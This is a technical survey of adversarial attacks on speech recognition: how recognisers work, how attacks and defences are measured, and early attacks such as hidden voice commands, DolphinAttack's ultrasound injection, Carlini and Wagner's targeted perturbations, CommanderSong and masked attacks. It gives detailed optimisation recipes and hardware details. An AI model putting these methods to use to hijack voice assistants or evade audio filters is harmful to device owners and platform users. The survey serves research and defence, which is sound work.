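# Adversarial Audio and Speech Recognition: How the Research Developed, Who Paid for It, and What Is Unsolved

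## How speech recognisers work and how attacks on them are measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. People use it to caption videos, dictate text and give spoken commands to phones and smart speakers. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put the error rate of good systems at about 2% of words for English audiobooks and about 25% for dinner-party talk recorded by distant microphones.

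Adversarial audio is sound deliberately altered or created to make a speech recogniser err where a human listener would not. For example, people might hear "turn off the light" while the software writes "open the front door". The signal an attacker adds to a recording is called the perturbation. Researchers have studied such attacks since the mid-2010s. The US defence agency DARPA paid for some of the work on defences through its research programme GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), for which it solicited proposals in 2019.

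### From waveform to text

A speech recording is a waveform, a list of sound-pressure readings, usually 16,000 per second. Most recognisers first convert this list into a spectrogram. The software cuts the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in about 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly according to how people perceive pitch. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives these settings for Whisper, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. With these settings, one second of speech becomes about 100 columns, or frames, of 80 numbers each.

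The recogniser now has 100 frames and has to produce four words. Two designs for getting from one to the other matter here.

A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) recogniser labels every frame with either a letter or a "blank". A fixed rule then merges runs of the same letter and deletes the blanks. The blank keeps double letters from being merged into one. With the blank written as an underscore, `o o f f _ f f` becomes "off", while `o o f f f f f` becomes "of".

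Many different labellings merge into the same text, so the probability of a transcript $Y$ given the audio $X$ is a sum over all of them:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \rightarrow Y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid X)$$

Here $A$ is one labelling that merges into $Y$, $a_t$ is its label at frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. The product reflects a strong assumption: once the audio is fixed, the label at one frame does not depend on the labels at the others. An attacker who wants "on" in place of "off" therefore has to tip the labels of a handful of frames from `f` to `n`. The error has no route into later words through the text, because a plain CTC recogniser keeps no record of what it has written. (The network underneath does take in neighbouring frames, so the damage need not stay exactly where the attacker put it.)

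A sequence-to-sequence recogniser has two parts. The encoder turns the whole spectrogram into a series of vectors, and the decoder writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each token depends on the audio and on every token before it:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

The decoder is in effect a language model that also has access to a recording. Jurafsky and Martin say this design is more accurate than CTC because it uses its earlier output. Relying on earlier output also creates weak points that a frame-by-frame labeller lacks.

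The first token is important because all later tokens build on it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper and found the first token especially hard to push towards a sentence of their choice. This is probably because the model can use the attacker's opening words to predict later tokens, but has only the sound to predict the first.

Multilingual recognisers add a token that identifies the language. Whisper predicts this token before it transcribes any words, unless the user has set the language, and a wrong prediction makes the decoder write in the wrong language for the rest of the clip. This is an easy target for an attacker, who has to change only one choice from a short list instead of a whole sentence.

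The decoder stops when it outputs an end-of-text token. Words go missing if the token comes too early, and the text runs on if it never comes. Radford and colleagues report that, even without an attacker, Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, skips the first or last words of a segment, or writes text unrelated to the audio. An attack on the decoder can exploit these faults.

### What the attacker computes

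Training adjusts a recogniser's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how improbable the model finds the correct transcript. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the sound. Write $x$ for the waveform, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $f$ for the recogniser, $L$ for the loss, $y$ for the true transcript and $y_t$ for a transcript of the attacker's choosing. An untargeted attack only spoils the correct transcript, by making it as improbable as possible:

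$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

A targeted attack forces a chosen transcript, by making that one probable:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y_t)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the perturbation small. Researchers measure the perturbation's size by the largest change to any single sample (the max-norm, or $L_\infty$) or by the square root of the summed squares of the changes (the $L_2$ norm). Without a limit, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the recording with another one.

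The standard way of solving either problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an untargeted attack under a max-norm limit, each step is

$$\delta_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_i + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_i), y))\big)$$

The perturbation after $i$ steps is $\delta_i$, which can start at zero. The gradient $\nabla_{\delta} L$ holds one number for each of the 16,000 samples, which gives the change in the loss if that sample rises a little. The function $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the direction of each number, up or down, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far every sample moves. The function $\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}$ then keeps every sample of the perturbation between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with $y_t$ and the plus sign with a minus.

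The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older and quicker attack that takes a single step of full size $\varepsilon$. More steps take more time. Olivier and Raj used 200 per recording, which took about two minutes on one data-centre processor for a mid-sized Whisper model. Defenders use the same calculation in adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes. The trainer replaces each training input with its perturbed version, then trains as usual.

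### Counting wrong words

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). Align the output with a reference transcript, count the words substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divide by the number of words in the reference ($N$):

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the speaker says "turn off the light" and the attacker wants "open the front door". Both have four words.

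| What the recogniser writes | Errors against the truth | WER against the truth | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn on the light | 1 substitution | 25% | 100% |
| (nothing) | 4 deletions | 100% | 100% |
| turn off the light the light the light the light | 6 insertions | 150% | 225% |
| open the front door | 4 errors | 100% | 0% |

An empty transcript has a word error rate of exactly 100%, and only extra words can push the rate higher. A rate far above 100% therefore suggests that the decoder kept producing words when it should have stopped. The highest rate reported in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) is 485.7%.

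WER gives every word equal weight, so the output in the table that reverses the speaker's command scores best against the true transcript. WER also counts harmless differences in style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spellings, contractions and similar variations before counting errors cut WER by up to half on several datasets, so figures from papers with different clean-up rules are not exactly comparable.

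Żelasko and colleagues separate three uses of WER, and most claims about attacks and defences need all three. Clean WER compares the output with the true transcript when there is no attack; measured with a defence switched on, it shows how much the defence reduces accuracy in ordinary use. Ground-truth WER makes the same comparison under attack. Target WER compares the output under attack with the attacker's sentence, so a lower value means a more successful attack. Their undefended sequence-to-sequence recogniser, built with the Espresso toolkit, had a clean WER of 4.4%. Under their strongest targeted attack, its ground-truth WER was 102.6% and its target WER was 4.0%, so it produced the attacker's sentences about as accurately as it normally transcribed the speaker's.

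A defence can make a transcript match the attacker's chosen sentence less closely without making it match what was actually said any better. When the same team added random noise to the input, which is the idea behind a defence called randomised smoothing, target WER rose from 4.0% to 24.7% but ground-truth WER stayed at 103%, so the transcript was still useless to the user.

### Measuring how faint the attack is

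A high error rate means little unless the size of the perturbation comes with it. The common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

A higher ratio of speech to perturbation means a fainter attack. At 0 dB the two are equally strong. At 20 dB the speech has 10 times the amplitude of the perturbation, at 30 dB about 32 times, and at 40 dB 100 times. Power ratios are the squares of these, so 40 dB is a factor of 10,000 in power. The max-norm limit converts roughly to decibels. In Olivier and Raj's tests, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ averaged 38 dB and $\varepsilon = 0.0015$ averaged 49 dB.

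SNR is a convenient way to limit the strength of a perturbation, and papers still use it; *TransferBreaker* (2026), on attacks that carry over between recognisers, varies the strength of its attacks this way. But it is a crude measure of what people hear, because it adds up energy over the whole clip. If all the energy of a perturbation at 40 dB is squeezed into one hundredth of the recording, its amplitude there is ten times greater than if it were spread evenly. That is only 20 dB below the average level of the speech, and a listener may well notice it if it falls in a pause. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports SNR together with two measures designed for speech, POLQA for perceived quality and ESTOI for intelligibility. These are still calculations, so a claim that people cannot hear an attack needs a listening test.

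### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The goal is targeted or untargeted, and the SNR or $\varepsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change the audio. The attacker's knowledge varies most between threat models. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in audio and read the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on another model and hopes it also works on the target.

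*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes attacks on seven defences for image classifiers, criticises authors for using "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to mean slightly different things. It proposes that any convincing threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

PGD as written above makes a new perturbation for each recording, so the attacker must first have the recording and some time to work on it. A universal perturbation is one fixed sound that works on many different recordings, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. An attacker can either alter a digital file or play the attack through a loudspeaker, in which case echo and background noise mix with the sound before it reaches the microphone. Olivier and Raj's attacks on Whisper alter digital files, and they concede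 that nobody could use these attacks as they stand against a person speaking live. But someone trying to get a video past an automatic filter for hateful speech has the file and enough time to alter it.

### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Some defences clean up the audio before it reaches the recogniser. An attack computed on the recogniser alone may well fail against such a defence, because the cleaning disturbs a finely tuned signal. That failure is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows about the cleaning step and includes it in the calculation. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, recommends running adaptive attacks against the full defence from end to end.

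A defence can seem much stronger when the attacker ignores it. One defence that Żelasko and colleagues tested passes the audio through a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from its spectrogram. They put it in front of DeepSpeech 2, a CTC recogniser that they had also trained on noisy speech. Under a PGD attack with a max-norm of 0.01, the defended system had a WER of 32.1% when the attacker ignored the vocoder. The WER rose to 76.7% when the attacker also computed gradients through the vocoder, and only this figure measures the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

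Even then, the number is a best case for the defender, because a stronger attack may exist. One test from the checklist is that an attack with many steps should do more harm than an attack with one. On the undefended Espresso system, at a max-norm of 0.01, single-step FGSM raised WER to 65.3%, but seven steps of PGD raised it only to 22.6%. Żelasko and colleagues traced this at least partly to label smoothing, a training method that softens the correct answers. Without it, PGD did more harm than FGSM. The 22.6% therefore doesn't show that the original system was robust, since a real attacker would use the more effective method.

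How robust a speech recogniser appears still depends on which attack is used to test it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that an existing attack, Muting Whisper, gives a small Whisper model a word error rate of 99.52%. After adversarial training, the same attack barely raises the error rate above its level on clean audio. The paper's own attack, which works differently, still keeps the error rate high, so testing with Muting Whisper alone would have made the defence look successful.

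### Three kinds of robustness

People call a recogniser "robust" for at least three different reasons, and success at one is poor evidence for the others.

A recogniser is robust to unfamiliar recordings if it copes with accents, microphones and topics outside its training data. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser trained on the audiobook collection LibriSpeech. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, but across the other 13 test sets wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%.

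Robustness to random noise means coping with hiss, traffic or chatter that nobody designed to do harm. Whisper also does well on this. Many of the 14 other models tested in the same paper beat it when the noise was very faint, but all of them did worse than Whisper once pub noise came within 10 dB of the speech.

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation within the limit, while noise tests measure the effect of a typical one. Random noise pushes 16,000 samples in unrelated directions, so most of the effect cancels out. PGD pushes each sample in the direction that increases the model's error. Olivier and Raj measured the difference on the largest Whisper model, which had a WER of 1.6% on clean audio. White noise as strong as the speech raised the WER to 32.6%, while a PGD perturbation at 35 dB, with less than a fiftieth of the speech's amplitude, raised it to 45.3%.

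They ran the same tests on a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit that was comparable in size to the "small" Whisper but trained only on LibriSpeech, which has about a thousand hours of speech, against Whisper's 680,000. Under white noise, Whisper had a much lower WER, 52.0% against 89.1%. Under the 35 dB attack it had almost no advantage, at 75.4% against 75.9%, though the attack was tested on only 75 recordings.

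## The first attacks, 2015 to 2019

### Commands that sound like noise

The earliest attacks did not hide anything in a person's speech. Researchers built new sounds, harsh and clearly audible, which a phone would obey and its owner would take for noise. In 2015, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cocaine Noodles*, showed that this worked on Google Now, then the voice assistant on Android phones. (The title is a phrase that Google Now often mistook for its wake phrase, "OK Google".)

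The attackers exploited a step that most recognisers of the time shared. The software first reduced each short frame of sound to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a small set of numbers that describe roughly how the frame's energy is spread across frequencies, and ignored the rest of the sound. The attackers computed the MFCCs of a spoken command at coarse settings and then rebuilt a waveform from them, which also added noise. The rebuilt sound kept the information the recogniser needed but lost much of what people use to follow speech.

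The team could not see inside Google's recogniser, so they tuned four settings by hand, including the frame length and the number of frequency bands, and used Google's public speech interface to find which versions it still transcribed. Two team members listened to about 500 candidates each, and the team picked 105 to try on paid listeners. They then played the commands that people found hardest to understand from speakers 30 cm away from a Samsung Galaxy S4, in a fairly quiet room. Every command worked, whether it woke the assistant, dialled a number, sent a text message or opened a website.

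More than 95% of listeners transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly. The median transcript of the mangled version had as many phoneme (speech sound) errors as the phrase has phonemes. People did better with "show facebook.com" than with "open xkcd.com", a less famous site, so some were probably guessing from context.

The following year, several of the same researchers joined a group at Berkeley and made the test harder. For *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) put the speakers about three metres from the phones in a conference room and played background recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. The phones, a Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, ran Google Now. Each phone figure below comes from 40 trials.

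| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, mangled | People, normal | People, mangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked poorly with "Call 911." People understood the mangled version better than the normal one, and the phones recognized it much less reliably. The researchers had chosen that version because they could not understand it themselves. They suggest that the phrase may be too familiar to Americans, and say that testing several candidates on outside listeners would have caught the problem.

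The same paper describes a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser from before the field adopted neural networks. Sphinx treats each speech sound as a short chain of states (a hidden Markov model) and uses a statistical formula to score how well each frame fits each state. The attackers knew the formula's parameters, so they could compute a sound that passed through the right states as quickly as possible. They used four frames for each speech sound, where a human speaker might take a dozen. The length of a state makes little difference to Sphinx, but people find such compressed speech very hard to follow.

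These sounds worked as files but failed when played through a loudspeaker, partly because they contained spikes too sharp for a speaker membrane to reproduce. The team therefore played each frame through a loudspeaker, recorded it, compared the recording's MFCCs with the ones they wanted and corrected the sound, repeating this about 50 times per frame. One command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours to make. Sphinx then recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcripts of the white-box commands had the right meaning, compared with 74% for ordinary speech.

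The 82% figure applies to one command, one loudspeaker and one microphone in a room chosen for its lack of noise and echo. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) later criticized hidden commands in general for often depending on white-box knowledge of one model and on particular microphones and speakers, and set out to remove both limits.

Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that a failed transcription in these listening tests does not prove that the listener heard meaningless noise, because people often know more about a sound than they can report. They tested this with five experiments adapted from research on human perception. Their argument matters for any claim that a sound contains nothing a person could recognise as speech, but it matters less for an attack in which the victim has only one chance to hear the command and isn't expecting it.

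### Ultrasound and the microphone

A hidden command still makes a noise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got rid of the noise by sending the command as ultrasound, above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. Phones are supposed to filter out such frequencies, but the filter comes after the microphone and amplifier, and these distort the signal slightly. Zhang and colleagues approximate the distortion by adding a squared term to the output:

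$$s_{out}(t) = A\,s_{in}(t) + B\,s_{in}^2(t)$$

The attacker varies the loudness of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$ in step with the voice command $m(t)$, much as an AM radio station does with a radio wave:

$$s_{in}(t) = (1 + m(t)) \cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

Squaring this signal gives

$$B\,s_{in}^2(t) = \frac{B}{2}\big(1 + 2m(t) + m^2(t)\big)\big(1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)\big)$$

The filter removes everything at ultrasonic frequencies. This leaves $B\,m(t)$, the spoken command at its normal pitch, plus a constant and some distortion from $m^2(t)$. The phone has in effect turned the ultrasound back into speech, which the recogniser transcribes.

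The team tried the attack on 16 kinds of device and seven recognisers, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, and succeeded on nearly all of them. The range varied widely with the hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from up to 175 cm away and an Amazon Echo from up to 165 cm, but an iPhone 5s only from up to 7.5 cm. An iPhone 6 Plus responded only to the wake phrase, from up to 2 cm. The team measured these distances using a laboratory signal generator and an ultrasonic speaker that produced 125 dB at 10 cm. A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, reached 27 cm.

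Siri posed another problem because it responds only to its owner's voice. The researchers trained it on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, and 35 of them activated it. They also activated it with a "Hey Siri" spliced together from pieces of "he", "cake", "city" and "carry".

Background noise also affected the success rate. An Apple Watch obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. Another 2017 paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands* by Song and Mittal, reports longer ranges of more than three metres for an Android phone and more than two for an Echo.

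In these attacks the recogniser correctly transcribes the signal that the microphone delivers, so making it more robust would not stop them. The remedy has to be in the hardware or in a check on the incoming sound. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on ten recordings, and it correctly classified all 14 recordings of "Hey Siri" in the test, a very small sample. A survey, *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), describes a later detector called EarArray, which uses the fact that ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound. It caught 99% of the inaudible commands.

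### A chosen sentence in any recording

Neither kind of attack can change an existing recording's transcript while leaving the audio sounding much the same. Researchers had done this with untargeted attacks by 2017. Targeted attacks were harder. According to Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Houdini was the best one available, and it could only produce transcripts that sounded similar to the original phrase. Carlini and Wagner's own attack could produce any phrase.

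They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser that labels 50 frames per second. They had its weights and fed it altered files directly. What they wanted was the quietest perturbation $\delta$ for which DeepSpeech writes exactly the target text $t$. "Exactly the target text" is a yes-or-no condition, though, and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They replaced it with the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target:

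$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{CTC}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the target text matters compared with quietness. The limit $\tau$ applies to the loudest sample of the perturbation, measured against the loudest sample of the recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

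This is the ratio, in decibels, of the perturbation's peak to the original audio's peak, so quieter attacks have more negative values. It differs from a sign-reversed SNR, which uses the energy of the whole clip.

Carlini and Wagner found that an attack which tries to minimise the peak directly tends to swing back and forth around a solution without settling. They got round this by shrinking the limit in stages:

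1. Set $\tau$ high and run gradient descent until DeepSpeech writes the target.
2. Lower $\tau$ and carry on from the perturbation already found.
3. Repeat until the search finds no further solution, and keep the last one that worked.

The attack passes the gradient back through the network and the MFCC calculation to the individual sound samples. This improved on the white-box attack on Sphinx, which built its sound one frame at a time. A single attack took about an hour on one consumer graphics card, or a few minutes per attack when the researchers ran ten at once.

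The test used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, each paired with ten wrong transcripts chosen at random. The attack produced the target transcript letter for letter in every case. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the recording's, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference in loudness between a quiet room and a person talking in it.

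The 100% success rate needs careful interpretation because the attack set no fixed limit on loudness, so a difficult pair could end in a louder perturbation instead of a failure. The 95% interval for loudness was −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the recording's.

Each extra letter in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more noise. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took noise of less than −45 dB. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to attack, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep those that do. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music with no speech in it as sentences, with noise at −20 dB, and output a letter for every frame, 50 per second, at −18 dB.

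They then made the attack quieter still by changing the loss. CTC loss keeps rewarding letters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the model writes "ABCX", the attack spends some of its effort on making the A even more like an A. The second version takes the alignment $\pi$ that the first attack found, one label $\pi_i$ for each frame $i$, and penalises a frame only while some other label scores higher:

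$$L = \sum_i c_i \max\Big(\max_{k \ne \pi_i} f_k^{\,i} - f_{\pi_i}^{\,i},\; 0\Big)$$

Here $f_k^{\,i}$ is the model's score for label $k$ at frame $i$. Each frame has its own weight $c_i$, so one letter that is hard to produce no longer forces extra noise on all the others. The mean noise level fell to −38 dB. But this version is sure to work only against greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring label in every frame. Against beam search, which compares many alignments before choosing a text, the output often came close to the target without matching it.

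None of these recordings worked when played aloud. This is probably because the method stops at the smallest perturbation that succeeds, which is only barely enough to change the transcript. Loudspeakers, echoes and microphones all alter the signal, and Carlini and Wagner found that even random noise too faint to affect the transcript of ordinary speech undid the attack. They could make the attack withstand that noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or withstand MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder, but they did not get it to withstand playback. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) later tested this kind of attack in simulated rooms and found a success rate of zero.

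### Songs through loudspeakers

A team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences solved the playback problem, at least for some equipment, by hiding spoken commands in songs (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *CommanderSong*). People already play music through loudspeakers, and a song is long enough to repeat a two-second command several times, only one of which has to succeed.

The attackers targeted Kaldi, an open-source toolkit whose recogniser combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. For each frame of audio, the network assigns a probability to each of several thousand states, which represent parts of speech sounds. The attackers ran an ordinary spoken command through Kaldi and recorded the sequence of states that produced the right text. They then used gradient descent to alter a song until the network produced the same sequence. For playback over the air, they optimised the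 song with simulated loudspeaker and background noise mixed in.

They made more than 200 such songs. Kaldi transcribed the hidden command in 100% of cases when given the song as a file and 96% when the song was played through the air. They also report that songs made using Kaldi worked against iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese recogniser whose code and model they did not have. This was an early sign that an attack might transfer to a closed service.

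Yuan and colleagues asked more than 200 people online to listen to the songs, and none identified the commands. This does not show that the changes were inaudible. Qin and colleagues say that CommanderSong adds a significant perturbation to the original audio, and a listener could easily hear that a song sounds rough without recognizing the command.

Also in 2018, Yakura and Sakuma built perturbations that still fooled a neural recogniser when played through a loudspeaker. According to Qin and colleagues, these were highly effective for phrases of two or three words but did not extend to the full sentences that Carlini and Wagner had used. The perturbations were also often much larger, and one was louder than the recording meant to hide it.

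### Hiding sound behind louder sound

The attacks so far limited the size of the perturbation to keep it quiet. Size is a poor guide to what people hear, because a loud sound can make a softer one at a nearby frequency inaudible. This effect is called psychoacoustic masking, and MP3 files are small partly because the encoder discards detail that masking would hide.

By the formulas that Qin and colleagues use, a steady tone at 1,000 Hz and 80 dB hides any tone at 1,100 Hz that is quieter than about 64 dB. It hides nothing at 4,000 Hz, where a person can still hear a tone at about −3 dB, the same as in silence. An attacker could therefore add a 60 dB tone at 1,100 Hz, with a tenth of the first tone's amplitude, and it should be inaudible. A 20 dB tone at 4,000 Hz would be audible, even though it has only a thousandth of the first tone's amplitude and looks much fainter than the 1,100 Hz tone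 when measured by SNR.

Two groups applied auditory masking to adversarial audio at about the same time. Schönherr and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi with a version they called psychoacoustic hiding. Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a sequence-to-sequence recogniser from Google, and say the two sets of results are not directly comparable because Kaldi still relied on a hidden Markov model for its final decision.

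Qin and colleagues first compute a masking threshold for the original recording, $\theta_x(k)$, which gives the loudest inaudible sound in each narrow frequency band $k$ of each short window. A second loss then measures how far the perturbation's level $\bar{p}_\delta(k)$ rises above that threshold, averaged over the bands:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor} \max\{\bar{p}_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\}$$

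The window length $N$ is 2,048 samples. Bands where the perturbation is already inaudible add nothing to the sum, so the attack has no reason to make it quieter there. The full objective adds this to the usual loss for the target sentence $y$, with a weight $\alpha$ between them:

$$\ell(x,\delta,y) = \ell_{net}(f(x+\delta),\, y) + \alpha\, \ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

For Lingvo, $\ell_{net}$ is again the negative logarithm of the target's probability, here called the cross-entropy.

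The team split the attack into two stages because minimising both terms from the start did not work well. A perturbation large enough to fool the recogniser easily is hard to push below the masking threshold.

The first stage sets $\alpha$ to zero and limits how much any sample can change, as Carlini and Wagner did. The limit starts at 2,000 (16-bit audio samples go up to about 32,768). Every ten steps, if Lingvo transcribes the audio as the target phrase, the program cuts the limit to 80% of its current value or of the perturbation's peak, whichever is lower. After 1,000 steps, this stage produces a small perturbation that works but may be audible.

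The second stage removes the size limit and adds the masking loss, with $\alpha$ starting at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the program checks whether the attack still works and, if it does, raises $\alpha$ by a fifth to give inaudibility more weight. Every 50 steps, it lowers $\alpha$ by a fifth if the attack has failed. The stage runs for 4,000 steps, during which the perturbation may grow wherever the speech masks it.

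The researchers took 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech and assigned each a target sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo transcribed every altered clip as its target sentence, without error. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips perfectly, with a word error rate (WER) of 4.47%. The results showed that an attacker who has the weights of a sequence-to-sequence recogniser can make it output a full sentence of the attacker's choice.

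### What the listeners heard

Qin and colleagues used human listeners to test the claim in their paper's title that the attacks were "imperceptible". They recruited 80 listeners online, dropped three who failed control questions and asked the rest to wear headphones. Each listener answered one kind of question about 20 samples or pairs of samples. For comparison, they also attacked the same clips with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same targets.

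| Question | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? (chose the unaltered clip) | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (answered yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

On the first question, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. This test is the closest to a real attack, since a victim has no original to compare with. Listeners who did have the original could tell the two apart more often than chance, and they improved with practice, by about 3% in the second half of the session. Masking made the attack much harder to hear than the older method did, but "imperceptible" is accurate only for someone who hears the altered clip alone.

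### Rooms that existed only in software

The masked attack failed in simulated rooms just as Carlini and Wagner's had. To fix this, Qin and colleagues stopped optimising for the clean file and optimised for its average result over many rooms:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\ell_{net}(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y)\big]$$

Here $t$ is one room, drawn from a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of rooms that differ in dimensions, echo time, and speaker and microphone positions. A simulator computes each room's echo and applies it to the audio. The attacker needs to know only the range of rooms the victim might be in. At each step, the program picks a room at random and adjusts the perturbation to work in it. This technique, called expectation over transformation, came from work on images, and Carlini and Wagner had already used it to make adversarial audio survive random noise.

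This attack also has two stages. The first searches for a perturbation that works in one random room, with a limit that shrinks as before. The second raises the limit by a fixed amount, 300 or 400 in the tests, and requires the perturbation to work in ten random rooms at once. The team built the attacks with 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them on 100 clips in 100 new rooms from the same distribution.

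| Audio in the simulated test rooms | Sentences exactly right | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Room attack, limit raised by 300 | 63.0% | 14.5% |
| Room attack, limit raised by 400 | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Room attack with masking | 49.7% | 23.0% |

The first row compares Lingvo's output with what the speaker said, and the other rows compare it with the attacker's sentence. Echo alone more than tripled the WER on ordinary speech. Under the same conditions, Lingvo's output matched the whole intended sentence about twice as often for the room attack as for real speakers.

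But listeners reported noise in all of their answers about the room attacks, compared with 6% for unaltered clips. The team applied masking to the room attacks to make the version in the last row. This failed on 19% of the clips, which no longer survived echo. The others worked about half the time, and listeners still reported noise in 83% of answers.

The attack that used only masking was hard to hear but failed under room acoustics, while the versions that withstood them were easy to hear. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they never got their attack to work fully over the air. Their simulator models echo, but a real attack would also have to work despite the distortion of a cheap loudspeaker and any other noise in the room.

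### What had fallen by 2019

By 2019, researchers had broken recognisers of very different designs. The table lists the main cases with the access that each attack needed.

| Recogniser | What the attacker had | How the sound arrived | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Now (Carlini and colleagues) | Ability to submit audio | Loudspeaker, about 3 m | 40% to 95%, depending on the command |
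| CMU Sphinx (Carlini and colleagues) | Full model | Loudspeaker, 0.5 m | 82% for one command |
| Siri, Alexa and others (Zhang and colleagues) | Knowledge of the device's hardware | Ultrasonic speaker, 2 to 175 cm | Nearly all devices |
| DeepSpeech (Carlini and Wagner) | Full model | File | 100% |
| Kaldi (Yuan and colleagues) | Full model | File; loudspeaker | 100%; 96% |
| Lingvo (Qin and colleagues) | Full model | File; simulated rooms | 100%; about 50% to 65% with room training |

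The evidence is strongest for attackers who have the model and can give it an audio file directly. Attackers could make Sphinx, DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo all transcribe words the attacker chose. These systems turn sound into text in four different ways, so the weakness is unlikely to come from a quirk of one architecture. An attacker with this access is also plausible, since anyone could download three of the systems for free, and products such as the Jasper voice assistant used Sphinx.

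There was much less evidence that attacks worked in real rooms. Those that succeeded over a loudspeaker used mangled commands, songs or phrases of two or three words. Among the full-sentence attacks on ordinary speech, Carlini and Wagner's did not work when played aloud, and Qin and colleagues' had been tested only with simulated echo. Tests of the hidden commands used one or two rooms, known speakers and a few phones.

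There was even less evidence about closed commercial services. The attacks on Google Now used sounds that people could plainly hear, and one of the three commands in the larger study was perfectly intelligible. DolphinAttack worked on many commercial assistants, but it exploited their microphones, so it does not show how their recognisers would handle a small perturbation. The remaining evidence comes from the songs that Yuan and colleagues tried on iFLYTEK. Qin and colleagues also cite two attacks from 2018 that query a recogniser without access to its internals, but describe them as separate from their own white-box work.

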